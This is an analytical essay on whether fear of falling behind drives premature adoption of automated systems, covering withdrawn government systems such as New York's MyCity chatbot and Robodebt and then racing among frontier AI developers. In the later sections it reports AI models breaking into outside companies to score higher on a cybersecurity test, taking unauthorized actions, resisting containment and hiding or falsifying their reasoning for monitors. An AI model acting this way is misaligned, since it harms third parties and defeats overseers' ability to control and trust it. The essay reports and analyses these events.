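Agencies sometimes launch a system without testing it properly, then withdraw it after it fails publicly. Withdrawn systems leave better records than most because journalists, auditors and judges have examined them. But those records mostly cover why a system was withdrawn. They rarely show whether officials adopted it in a rush to look modern, as critics often conclude from the withdrawal.

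### Sixty-one cancelled systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report by the research group Data Justice Lab, has one of the fullest lists of automated decision systems that governments had paused or cancelled. It covers 61 systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. The report counts any technical system that helps or replaces human decisions, so the list includes simple rules as well as AI. Between February and September 2020, the lab asked researchers and campaign groups which cancellations they knew of, and searched news reports and government documents for more.

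Agencies stopped 31 of the systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development, so they had at least piloted 40. The other 18 entries are bans or moratoriums, mostly on facial recognition. They aren't rollbacks because they came before any known use, although Redden and colleagues suspect that some of the police forces had already tried the technology.

The researchers also recorded what contributed to each decision. The reasons overlap, with an average of more than two per system.

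| What contributed to the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other reasons | 5 |
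| The company withdrew the product | 3 |

In nine of the 19 cases, the "legal action" was a city council ban, so at most ten involved a lawsuit or formal complaint.

Doubts about effectiveness matter most in judging whether a system was adopted too early, because an agency that tests a tool properly should have most of its doubts before deployment. But the 31 systems that officials doubted are not the same group as the 31 that they stopped after use began, and the published totals don't show how far the two groups overlap. Some of the doubts may have come from pilots that found problems before deployment, as pilots are meant to.

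Redden and colleagues didn't count the reasons for adopting the systems. They describe agencies trying to save money, target resources better and experiment, often while their budgets were shrinking. The types of system on the list fit that description fairly well. Of these, 32 were used in policing and law, and another 12 in welfare and detecting benefit fraud. A mayor gains little prestige from a fraud system that nobody outside the agency knows about, and in many of these cases the public learned of the system only from the press.

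### Later counts

All of this predates ChatGPT. In October 2025, Chappidi and Singh searched a public database of AI incidents for *To Build or Not to Build* (2026). Of its 2,109 entries, 91 described a system that a company or public body had abandoned between 2016 and 2025. In 77 of the 91 (85%), the organisation had already deployed the system.

They also surveyed people who work on AI systems, because they expected the database to miss projects that failed early. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 abandoned systems and five more that they thought their organisation should have abandoned. Their reasons were very different from those in the database.

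| Contributing reason | Incident database (91 cases) | Practitioner survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 89% | 18% |
| Difficulties in development, including poor performance | 25% | 82% |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4% | 53% |

The survey is very small, and the researchers recruited through their professional networks. Even so, it's hard to believe that only 4% of abandoned AI projects run short of money, time or skill. Outsiders can see that a chatbot insults people, but they can't see that the only engineer who understood it has left. One respondent's organisation abandoned a chatbot for public assistance applications after it reached deployment, and would reconsider it if employees had more time.

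Two of the survey cases may reflect a fear of falling behind. In one, an organisation had been building its own language model to compete with industry. In the other, a respondent warned that a tool for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Chappidi and Singh don't say whether either case involved a public body.

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied how organisations come to abandon a system that critics consider harmful. They compared 40 campaigns against public and private systems. In 24 of these cases, the owner abandoned the system. Typically, somebody discovers the system or the harm it does, critics gather evidence and publicise it, and the owner argues with them before deciding whether to repair or abandon the system. The effects often continue after a system is abandoned,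 because most owners don't revisit the decisions it has already made.

Institutions responded much faster when a system drew publicity. Oregon's human services department had been running a project to screen child welfare calls with a software tool for four years when the Associated Press reported on it. Two weeks later, the department decided to stop using the tool. Critics who had to go to court waited much longer. In Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours on a case about an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care budgets.

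Oregon's quick reversal suggests that bad publicity can influence an agency, but it doesn't show that the agency adopted the tool to get good publicity. Most owners that abandoned a system did so by choice, and few publicly explained why. Johnson and colleagues suspect that unstated reasons, such as financial projections, also played a part.

### Why withdrawals are hard to interpret

These lists can't show whether fear makes failure more likely, because they include only failures that somebody noticed. Suppose agencies adopt 100 tools out of fear and another 100 to meet a demonstrated need, and 30 in each group fail. Agencies hold launch events for the first group, so reporters test those tools, and agencies publicly withdraw 15 of the 30 that fail. The second group gets less attention, so only three of its failures become known. A researcher would find 18 withdrawn systems, 15 of them (83%)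 adopted out of fear, even though both groups failed equally often.

The bias could also run the other way. If the officials who launched the 15 exposed failures are too embarrassed to withdraw 12 of them, the researcher will find three withdrawals from each group. Fear will then seem to have no effect on the number of withdrawals, even though it is keeping 12 bad tools in use.

A withdrawal doesn't prove that adoption was premature either. An agency may lose a well-tested tool because the vendor goes bankrupt, the law changes or a new government has other priorities. It may also drop a good tool after an unfair news story. And an agency can keep using a premature system for years if it receives no complaints or ignores them. When Johnson and colleagues wrote, Jordan was still using an algorithm to allocate cash assistance despite a campaign against it.

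Records of individual cases are therefore more useful than the totals. Speeches, contracts, audits and inquiries can at least show what officials said they needed, what they tested and how they reacted to bad news.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's chatbot for business owners is probably the best-documented case in which reputation is a plausible motive, but it also began with a real problem. In 2022, Mayor Eric Adams signed a law to create a single portal for small businesses, and a commission of business owners recommended something similar, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan* (2023). At the launch in October 2023, Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, said owners had mostly told him they struggled to raise capital and find their way around city government. The city's chief technology officer said more than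 70% of calls to 311, the city's information line, were requests for information.

This was good evidence for a portal but much weaker evidence for a chatbot that writes its own answers, since a portal with a better search page might have met the same need. The speakers at the launch did not compare the two.

New York City officials made large claims about the city's chatbot. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023) of the event, Mayor Adams promised "accurate and correct information" and said that New York, unlike other municipalities, was not running away from AI. He also wanted to "keep New York City in the lead". When a reporter asked how much the city had spent on the chatbot, officials said they would follow up later.

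Adams also said, "We must catch up, we must move faster". He may have meant catching up with ordinary standards of service rather than admitting fear, because he had just complained that residents were listening to half an hour of hold music. His remark that the city had "a real 8‑track mindset in an iPhone age" is better evidence that he worried about looking outdated.

Some evidence of hurry comes from inside the project. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes a recording of Rakesh Malhotra, whose company helped develop the chatbot. He said that Kim's team always asked how to get to yes, and worked through concerns but "not as a means to slow things down". Malhotra meant this as praise, and a team that badly wanted to help small businesses might have worked the same way.

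The evidence of testing is thin. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's MyCity System* (2025) describes a one-page summary of a 2023 test, with too little detail to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The technology office said it does run such tests. Some members of the business owners' commission tried the new website before launch, but people can find a website easy to use without knowing that its legal advice is wrong.

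In March 2024, The Markup and the newsroom THE CITY reported that New York City's AI chatbot often gave businesses wrong answers about the law. It said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law* (Offenhartz, 2024) reports that the chatbot was still giving dangerous answers a few days later. It suggested that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. Asked whether a restaurant could serve cheese that a rodent had nibbled, it said yes, as long as the restaurant assessed the damage and told the customers.

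### How the city reacted

Adams admitted that some of the answers were wrong but kept the chatbot online. He said that "only those who are fearful" would give up on a technology because it wasn't yet working as they wanted, and predicted that people would come to New York to see the best chatbot system in the world. The city added warnings, improved some answers and limited which questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025, it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

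Expanding a chatbot after such well-publicised errors looks motivated more by a wish to seem modern than by evidence. But Adams may have believed that it would improve, as many chatbots did in those years. He had also championed it in public, so withdrawing it would have been embarrassing even if he had launched it only to help businesses.

The later evidence on accuracy is disputed. In July and August 2025, people asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions but rated only 70 of its answers, 50 of them negatively. The technology office divided the negative ratings by the number of questions and got about 2%, while the New York City Comptroller divided them by the number of ratings and got 71%. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often the chatbot was wrong, because annoyed users are more likely to leave a rating, and a shopkeeper who gets a clear but false answer may be satisfied with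 it.

The technology office also claimed the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors recalculated the August figures using all the questions people had asked, and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also found that the chatbot could refuse a question about business waste and then answer the same question in detail. Even at 95%, it would have got about 110 of those 2,200 questions wrong, and some were about what the law allows.

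The cost is also unclear. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on the chatbot's foundations alone. The AI Now Institute (2024) told the city council that the financial details were unclear because the city's agreement with Microsoft, which supplied the underlying AI service, wasn't public. The $100 million often cited for the project is for the whole MyCity portal, including an online childcare application that people have used more than 120,000 times.

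If people had used the chatbot at the 2025 rate throughout its roughly 28 months of operation, they would have asked about 31,000 questions. The $600,000 would then come to about $19 a question, before any running costs. This estimate is rough, because use probably rose after the press coverage in 2024, but the city might have got better value from a few more people answering its phones.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, ended the project. In January 2026, when reporters asked what he would cut to help close a $12 billion budget gap, he named the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". A member of his transition team had read the press reports and suggested cutting it to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended.

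The record contains no evidence that the chatbot had suddenly got worse. Withdrawing it would have embarrassed Adams, but it let Mamdani criticise his predecessor and save a little money. The timing of the withdrawal therefore reflects the change of mayor more than when the city could have known that the chatbot was unreliable.

The notice also shows how a city can call a system a pilot when it is in practice a deployment. The chatbot carried a beta label from the start, and officials told the auditors that they had no plans to remove it. But any business owner could ask the chatbot for advice about the law, and the city had not specified what result would end the trial.

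The record is strong evidence that New York deployed the chatbot prematurely, and moderate evidence that reputation was one of the motives. It is weaker evidence of fear of falling behind, because Adams was boasting that New York was first. Fu and Li's model, in which politicians launch reforms to look able, fits an early adopter like New York better than imitation does. The 2022 law means the city would have built some kind of business portal anyway, so reputation can explain at most the choice of a chatbot and the decision to launch it in that condition.

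### The Los Angeles school district's "Ed"

The Los Angeles school district launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024. It was supposed to give students personal help with their learning and save parents from searching several systems for grades, attendance and bus times. Like Adams, Superintendent Alberto Carvalho presented the project as a national first.

The district's chatbot, Ed, failed mainly because of its supplier. AllHere, the small company that built Ed, furloughed most of its staff within about three months of the launch, and the district switched the chatbot off. By then the district had paid about half of a contract worth up to $6 million. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors.

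Testing the chatbot's answers wouldn't have revealed that AllHere was running out of money. To be ready to deploy, the district also needed to examine the company's finances and have another way to provide the service. If the founder misled investors about those finances, the district may have been misled too, so its mistake is harder to judge than New York's.

Carvalho's claims make reputation a plausible motive, but any superintendent would praise a new project at its launch. Ed was also online too briefly to show whether the district would have kept a bad chatbot to protect its image.

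### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two of the most harmful systems on the Data Justice Lab's list had little to do with a wish to look modern. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's government used the Robodebt scheme to demand repayment of welfare benefits that people had often been entitled to. Michigan's unemployment agency wrongly accused people of fraud using MiDAS, which automated its fraud decisions from 2013 to 2015. Both systems compared records and applied fixed rules rather than using modern AI.

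Robodebt's main error was to take a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she was claiming benefits. She would get a letter about the discrepancy, and unless she could find old payslips to prove otherwise, the government would demand money back.

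MiDAS also looked for discrepancies, such as differences between what a worker and an employer had reported, and could treat them as fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of the fully automated fraud findings and found that about 93% were wrong. Redden and colleagues point out that both schemes made people prove they didn't owe money, instead of requiring the government to prove they did. Their case studies describe wrongful debt collection, bankruptcy, illness and family breakdown.

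Money and fraud control explain these systems much better than fear of falling behind. The Australian government introduced Robodebt as a budget measure to recover large sums from welfare recipients, and officials were under pressure to deliver the savings. In 2023, a royal commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income to calculate debts would need a change in the law. Michigan's agency wanted to catch fraud and collect penalties. It had no one to impress with its system, which most claimants knew nothing about until it accused them.

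Both governments deployed their systems without good evidence that they worked and without enough people to catch the errors, although neither seems to have feared falling behind. Premature deployment is therefore little evidence of an agency's motive. The two schemes seem to have done far more harm than the two chatbots, perhaps because people can't ignore a debt notice the way they can ignore a chatbot.

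Criticism didn't stop these schemes quickly either. Robodebt lasted nearly four years despite critical reviews, press coverage and campaigns. New York's decision to keep its chatbot is at most weak evidence that Adams cared about looking modern, because governments also cling to systems they adopted to save money.

### Stopping before deployment

An agency that stops a project early may be doing what it should. In January 2025, the Guardian reported that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions had dropped at least half a dozen AI prototypes, including one to help jobcentre staff advise people looking for work and another to speed up disability benefit payments. The newspaper learned this through freedom of information requests, and officials told it little about why each project had ended.

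A department that tries several ideas and takes only some of them further is using its pilots properly, although the report presented the dropped prototypes as a setback for the government's AI plans. The government was promoting AI strongly that same month, so the department was apparently able to drop projects despite pressure to show progress.

The department may not have dropped the right prototypes. A prototype can end because it gave bad advice, because its budget ran out, or because its manager changed jobs. Publishing a page on each project, with the test result and the reason for stopping, would let other agencies learn from it. It might also help the department, which could present a dropped prototype as a finding before a newspaper reported it as a failure.

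The German state of Baden-Württemberg was more open about PRECOBS, which predicts where burglaries are likely. It asked independent researchers to evaluate the tool during a trial, and their findings informed its decision not to adopt it. Redden and colleagues recommend this kind of evaluation as good practice, yet they include PRECOBS in their 61 cancelled systems, alongside Robodebt. Treating all 61 as reckless adoptions would therefore miscount a careful trial.

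### How strongly each record supports fear

The grades in this table are judgements about the public record, so new documents could change them.

| Case | Main evidence about motive | Support for fear of falling behind | Support for premature deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MyCity chatbot | Talk of leading other cities, and expansion after public errors | Weak to moderate (moderate for reputation more broadly) | Strong |
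| Ed | The superintendent's claim to a national first | Weak | Moderate |
| Robodebt | A budget measure to recover money | Very weak | Strong |
| MiDAS | Fraud control and penalties | Very weak | Strong |
| UK prototypes | Little public evidence | None | None, because the department didn't deploy them |

No case is graded as strong evidence that fear drove adoption, partly because the most useful documents are missing. For MyCity, these would be the messages between officials in the months before October 2023. The grade should rise sharply if the messages show that somebody wanted more testing and the mayor's office refused because another city was about to launch a chatbot. It should fall if they show that officials considered a better search page and rejected it because business owners in trials preferred the chatbot.

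Researchers could also find cancelled systems through public registers instead of relying on scandals. Redden and colleagues mention that Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York publish registers of their algorithms. A researcher could take every system on one of these registers in a given year and check two years later which were gone, including those whose removal got no press coverage. If agencies also had to record why they wanted each system before deploying it, the researcher could then check whether systems adopted to keep up with others failed more often.

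## Racing between frontier AI developers

No public register lists the safety tests that frontier developers planned, shortened or skipped. The case that these companies race at the expense of safety therefore rests mostly on theory, their published policies and what their employees tell reporters.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

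A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose two invented developers, Heron and Marlin, know each other's capabilities. Heron leads by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5 for both. If Heron chooses a safety level of 0.6, Marlin can overtake it by choosing one just below 0.4. Marlin would then have almost a 40% chance of a success worth 1, so overtaking is worth about 0.4. Letting Heron win is worth only 0.3, because Heron would succeed 60% of the time and its success is worth 0.5 to Marlin. Marlin therefore cuts its safety level. Heron cuts its own slightly to regain the lead, Marlin cuts again, and so on.

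The cutting stops when Marlin no longer gains from overtaking. If Heron's lead is Δ, Marlin needs a safety level of *s* − Δ to catch up, and winning at that level is worth *s* − Δ. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when

*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, Heron wins the race at a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If its lead were 0.5 or more, it could take full precautions and still win.

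Both developers would be better off if Heron won with full precautions. Heron would get 1 instead of 0.4, and Marlin would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But Marlin could then do better than 0.5 by overtaking Heron with a safety level just under 0.8, so an agreement would need some way to stop Marlin from breaking it.

### Why knowing more can be dangerous

In the cascade model, cities chose better when they shared what they knew, but in this race sharing can increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, skill decides most races. When it is small, a team can easily win by cutting safety. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

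| Maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 2, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about capabilities has an even chance of winning without cutting safety, and any cut would endanger a win it might have had anyway. Once capabilities are public, two nearly level teams know that a small cut could decide the race. A team with a comfortable lead takes no risks, but when µ is 2, teams without this information take none either, so the close races raise the total risk.

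When µ and *e* are both low, as in the bottom row, public information is safer than private information, although ignorance is safer than both. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger grows the more teams know is therefore slightly too strong.

Adding competitors usually raises the chance of disaster. With µ = 2, *e* = 1 and no information, that chance is zero for two teams and 60% for five.

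### What the model leaves out

In the model, only one developer wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. If several companies can sell powerful AI at the same time, coming second is less of a loss, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If *e* fell from 0.5 to 0.2 in the example, Heron would take full precautions. But a company that comes second can also cause a disaster. If three developers each had a safety level of 0.9 and their risks were independent, the chance that all three avoided a disaster would be only 73%.

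In a model where the race ends in a single moment, no developer can have a near miss and slow down. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race with many rounds, in which developers that skip precautions move faster but risk setbacks and penalties. When dominance can be reached soon, developers that ignore safety win and society is worse off. When it is far off, society would benefit under some conditions from developers taking more risks. The paper concludes that regulating every kind of race in the same way may not work as intended.

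Safety measures can slow AI developers down, but weak precautions can also cause delays. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs in August 2026. The breach happened when OpenAI's models broke into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

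Safety might also help a company compete. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. Amodei is describing his own company, and he also calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". But if he is right about recruitment, some precautions make a developer more capable instead of slowing it down.

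### What developers promise if rivals go ahead

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, allows the company to relax its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

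Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting this framework. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version, so the clause apparently still applied then.

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund describe this in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of the policy, which separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). In the July revision (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), Anthropic says of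 the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic says that if it paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not yet happened. It still makes three promises that depend on its competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of its research staff at a competitive cost or contribute to a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

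| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
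| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

None of these promises requires a delay when the race is close and one competitor has weak safeguards, even though the race model predicts the most danger there. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If it goes ahead largely because other developers pose similar risks anyway, the decision needs approval from its board and a separate oversight trust as well as its executives. It also admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

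The race model only partly supports Anthropic's reasoning. Suppose Heron kept full precautions whatever Marlin did. Marlin would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8 and would have no reason to cut further. In this example, Heron would get half of 0.8, or 0.4, the same as it gets from racing, and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to about 20%.

That result holds only if competition with Heron is what makes Marlin careless. If Marlin would have weak safeguards anyway, as Anthropic fears some of its competitors would, Heron's withdrawal may make things worse. Withdrawing would also do little good if a third developer were close behind Marlin, since those two would then race each other. Whether a careful developer should stay in the race depends heavily on how its rivals would behave without it, and neither company can determine that from its framework.

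Anthropic's explanation is good evidence that a developer changed a safety policy because of what it expected its rivals to do, but it doesn't show that the company skipped any safety work. Anthropic may have had other reasons, and citing competitors sounds better than admitting that a promise was too hard to keep. The change may also be smaller than it looks. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the revision, that earlier versions already allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers weren't following similar ones.

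The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. That sounds more like racing in practice, but OpenAI also used automated tests, which can shorten a review without making it less careful.

### Employees who doubt their own models

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version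 of it for the people monitoring them.

Some of the employees think researchers can fix the problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. The companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility starts in training, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson also pointed to a delay in training a recent model.

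The report is hard to dismiss as the complaint of a few unhappy employees, because it has two dozen sources. Still, they don't show what share of the staff agree, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. The report is also mixed evidence about racing. A company under pressure only to release first would release its strongest model, and these companies haven't. But they kept building stronger models before they could control the ones they had, which could well be racing at an earlier stage.

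Keeping a model internal can even help a company in the race. If Heron uses an unreleased model to build the next one, it pulls further ahead without giving customers anything. Some risks also arise before release, since Mills reports that unreleased models were behind the Hugging Face breach.

### Pauses and delays

Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless both stopped work that could have kept them ahead. After incidents reported in late July 2026, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It also paused outside pre-release cybersecurity tests and briefly stopped its own (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). OpenAI had already paused training after the Hugging Face breach.

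These pauses followed public embarrassments, so they don't show that either company would slow down without one. They also came close together, which limited how much ground each company lost to the other. Both points apply less to Anthropic's next delay. In November, it postponed the main training run of its next model by six weeks, to January, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by then. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had caused the delay and that the company "undertook it proactively".

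Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). To slow its own development, the company plans to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. A 14-day wait would add 25% to an eight-week development cycle, but only about 8% to a six-month one.

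Anthropic's delay in November is the strongest evidence here against simple racing, because it came before any known failure and affected training as well as release. But it doesn't refute the race model, in which a developer with a large enough lead takes full precautions. A careful company and one that is comfortably ahead can therefore behave the same way. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to see what Anthropic does when it believes a competitor is about to overtake it.

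Critics also see commercial motives for caution. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos to the public, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company's later call for a pause came days after it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its abilities. But going weeks without training is an expensive way to get publicity, and a company could be sincerely worried and still benefit from saying so.

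OpenAI says that its pause also hurt its competitive position. In late November it proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards work before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground. The proposal doesn't yet specify the first limit or what a developer would have to do to pass it. Even so, it fits a company that feels trapped in a race better than one that is happy to be in it, although OpenAI would also benefit if its competitors slowed down.

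### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can't measure any of the quantities in the race model. They don't know how far ahead a company's unreleased models are, how much its leaders would mind losing, or what safety work it would have done without competitors. Even a public delay is hard to interpret. Anthropic says it would have started training in November, but outsiders can't rule out that it was also waiting for chips or data.

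The best evidence of racing would be a developer's own test plans. If a company cut testing from a scheduled eight weeks to three in the week after a rival's launch, with no new evidence that its model was safe, competition would be the likely reason. If it kept to its schedule through several such launches, the claim that rivals rush its testing would be much weaker. Neither company is known to have published such a record.

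Developers can't see these things about one another either, which makes a joint pause difficult. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. It warned that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026).

In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Amodei says Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. These assessors could check whether a promised pause happened, if they can see the training systems and are free to report what they find.

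The race model suggests caution in publishing information about AI developers. News that a rival has strong safeguards could reassure a developer, but news that the rival is only slightly behind could make it cut corners. OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Developers need a shared measure like this to agree on limits, but it could also show them how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues also noted, however, that keeping capabilities secret can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. Assessors could keep capability results private and publish only whether the safeguards were adequate, but competitors would then have to trust that verdict without seeing how strong the model was.

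## What agency behaviour implies for developers

Public agencies leave contracts, audits and council minutes behind, so outsiders know much more about how they make decisions than about how frontier developers do. Someone might therefore try to learn about developers from agencies:

1. Some agencies copy others even though being first wins them little.
2. Imitation therefore doesn't need a large prize.
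3. Developers face similar pressure from peers, investors and the press, and they also compete for a large prize.
4. So part of their haste may come from imitation or mistaken beliefs about rivals, and not from strategic necessity.

If the conclusion is true, it affects what would slow developers down. A developer that really has to hurry will fall behind if it waits, whatever it believes. One that is copying its rivals might slow down when they do, and one that has misjudged them might slow down when it learns it was wrong.

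### How well the premises hold

There is modest evidence that agencies copy each other, but the clearest of it concerns software packages and medicines, not whether to adopt AI. Being first may also benefit an institution's leader more than the institution. Tarrow gains almost nothing from launching a chatbot before Belling does, but a Chinese city leader who installed DeepSeek early may have hoped for a promotion. Similarly, a team leader at a developer may gain more from an early launch than the company does.

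The second premise follows from the first, and the cascade model also supports it, because nobody in that model gains anything by going first. But the model shows only that imitation can happen without a reward for being early. It does little to explain why agencies rush to adopt when they can see such a reward.

There is good evidence that investors are putting pressure on developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, which he calls "not good growth". He also estimates that the company has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing, which is roughly twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company with commitments this large has to keep growing quickly, even if it ignores its rivals.

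Anthropic's shareholders have less power than those of most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance their financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust can choose most of the board. Investors can still sell their shares or pay less for them, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the duty to the public might lead some to do so.

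The conclusion is only that imitation *may* explain part of developers' haste. This is easy to accept but not very informative, because it would be true whether imitation explained 2% of the haste or 60%.

### Where developers differ from agencies

Developers know far more about AI than city officials do. When a rival releases a model, other developers can test it the same day, so they have less reason to treat the release itself as evidence. There are also few developers, and a long cascade needs many followers. Both differences make blind copying less likely. Copying to protect a reputation could still happen, because Scharfstein and Stein's model requires only two managers and an employer who compares them.

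Developers also lose money by being late. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower quarter partly to its models having become less useful relative to the competition, including OpenAI's Astra. A city doesn't lose comparable sums when its neighbour has a better chatbot. This difference is the most serious weakness in the analogy, because the financial loss is a sufficient reason for developers to hurry, and most agencies don't face it.

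The comparison between agencies and developers holds better for safety than for products, because developers get faster feedback on products. A developer finds out within weeks whether customers like a model, but it can skip safety tests for years without learning what it risked. If shorter testing raised the chance of a serious incident from 1% to 3% per release, a developer that tested properly would have a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without an incident, and one that shortened its tests would have a 74% chance, so a clean record would hardly distinguish the two. When results are this hard to interpret, developers can easily adopt what everyone else is doing as the standard, much as cities do when they can't tell whether their chatbots work.

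Imitation is more harmful among developers than among agencies, because developers create the risk, while a careless city that buys their tools mostly harms its own residents. This doesn't make developers more likely to imitate each other, but it would be worth looking for imitation among them on weaker evidence than would justify the effort for cities.

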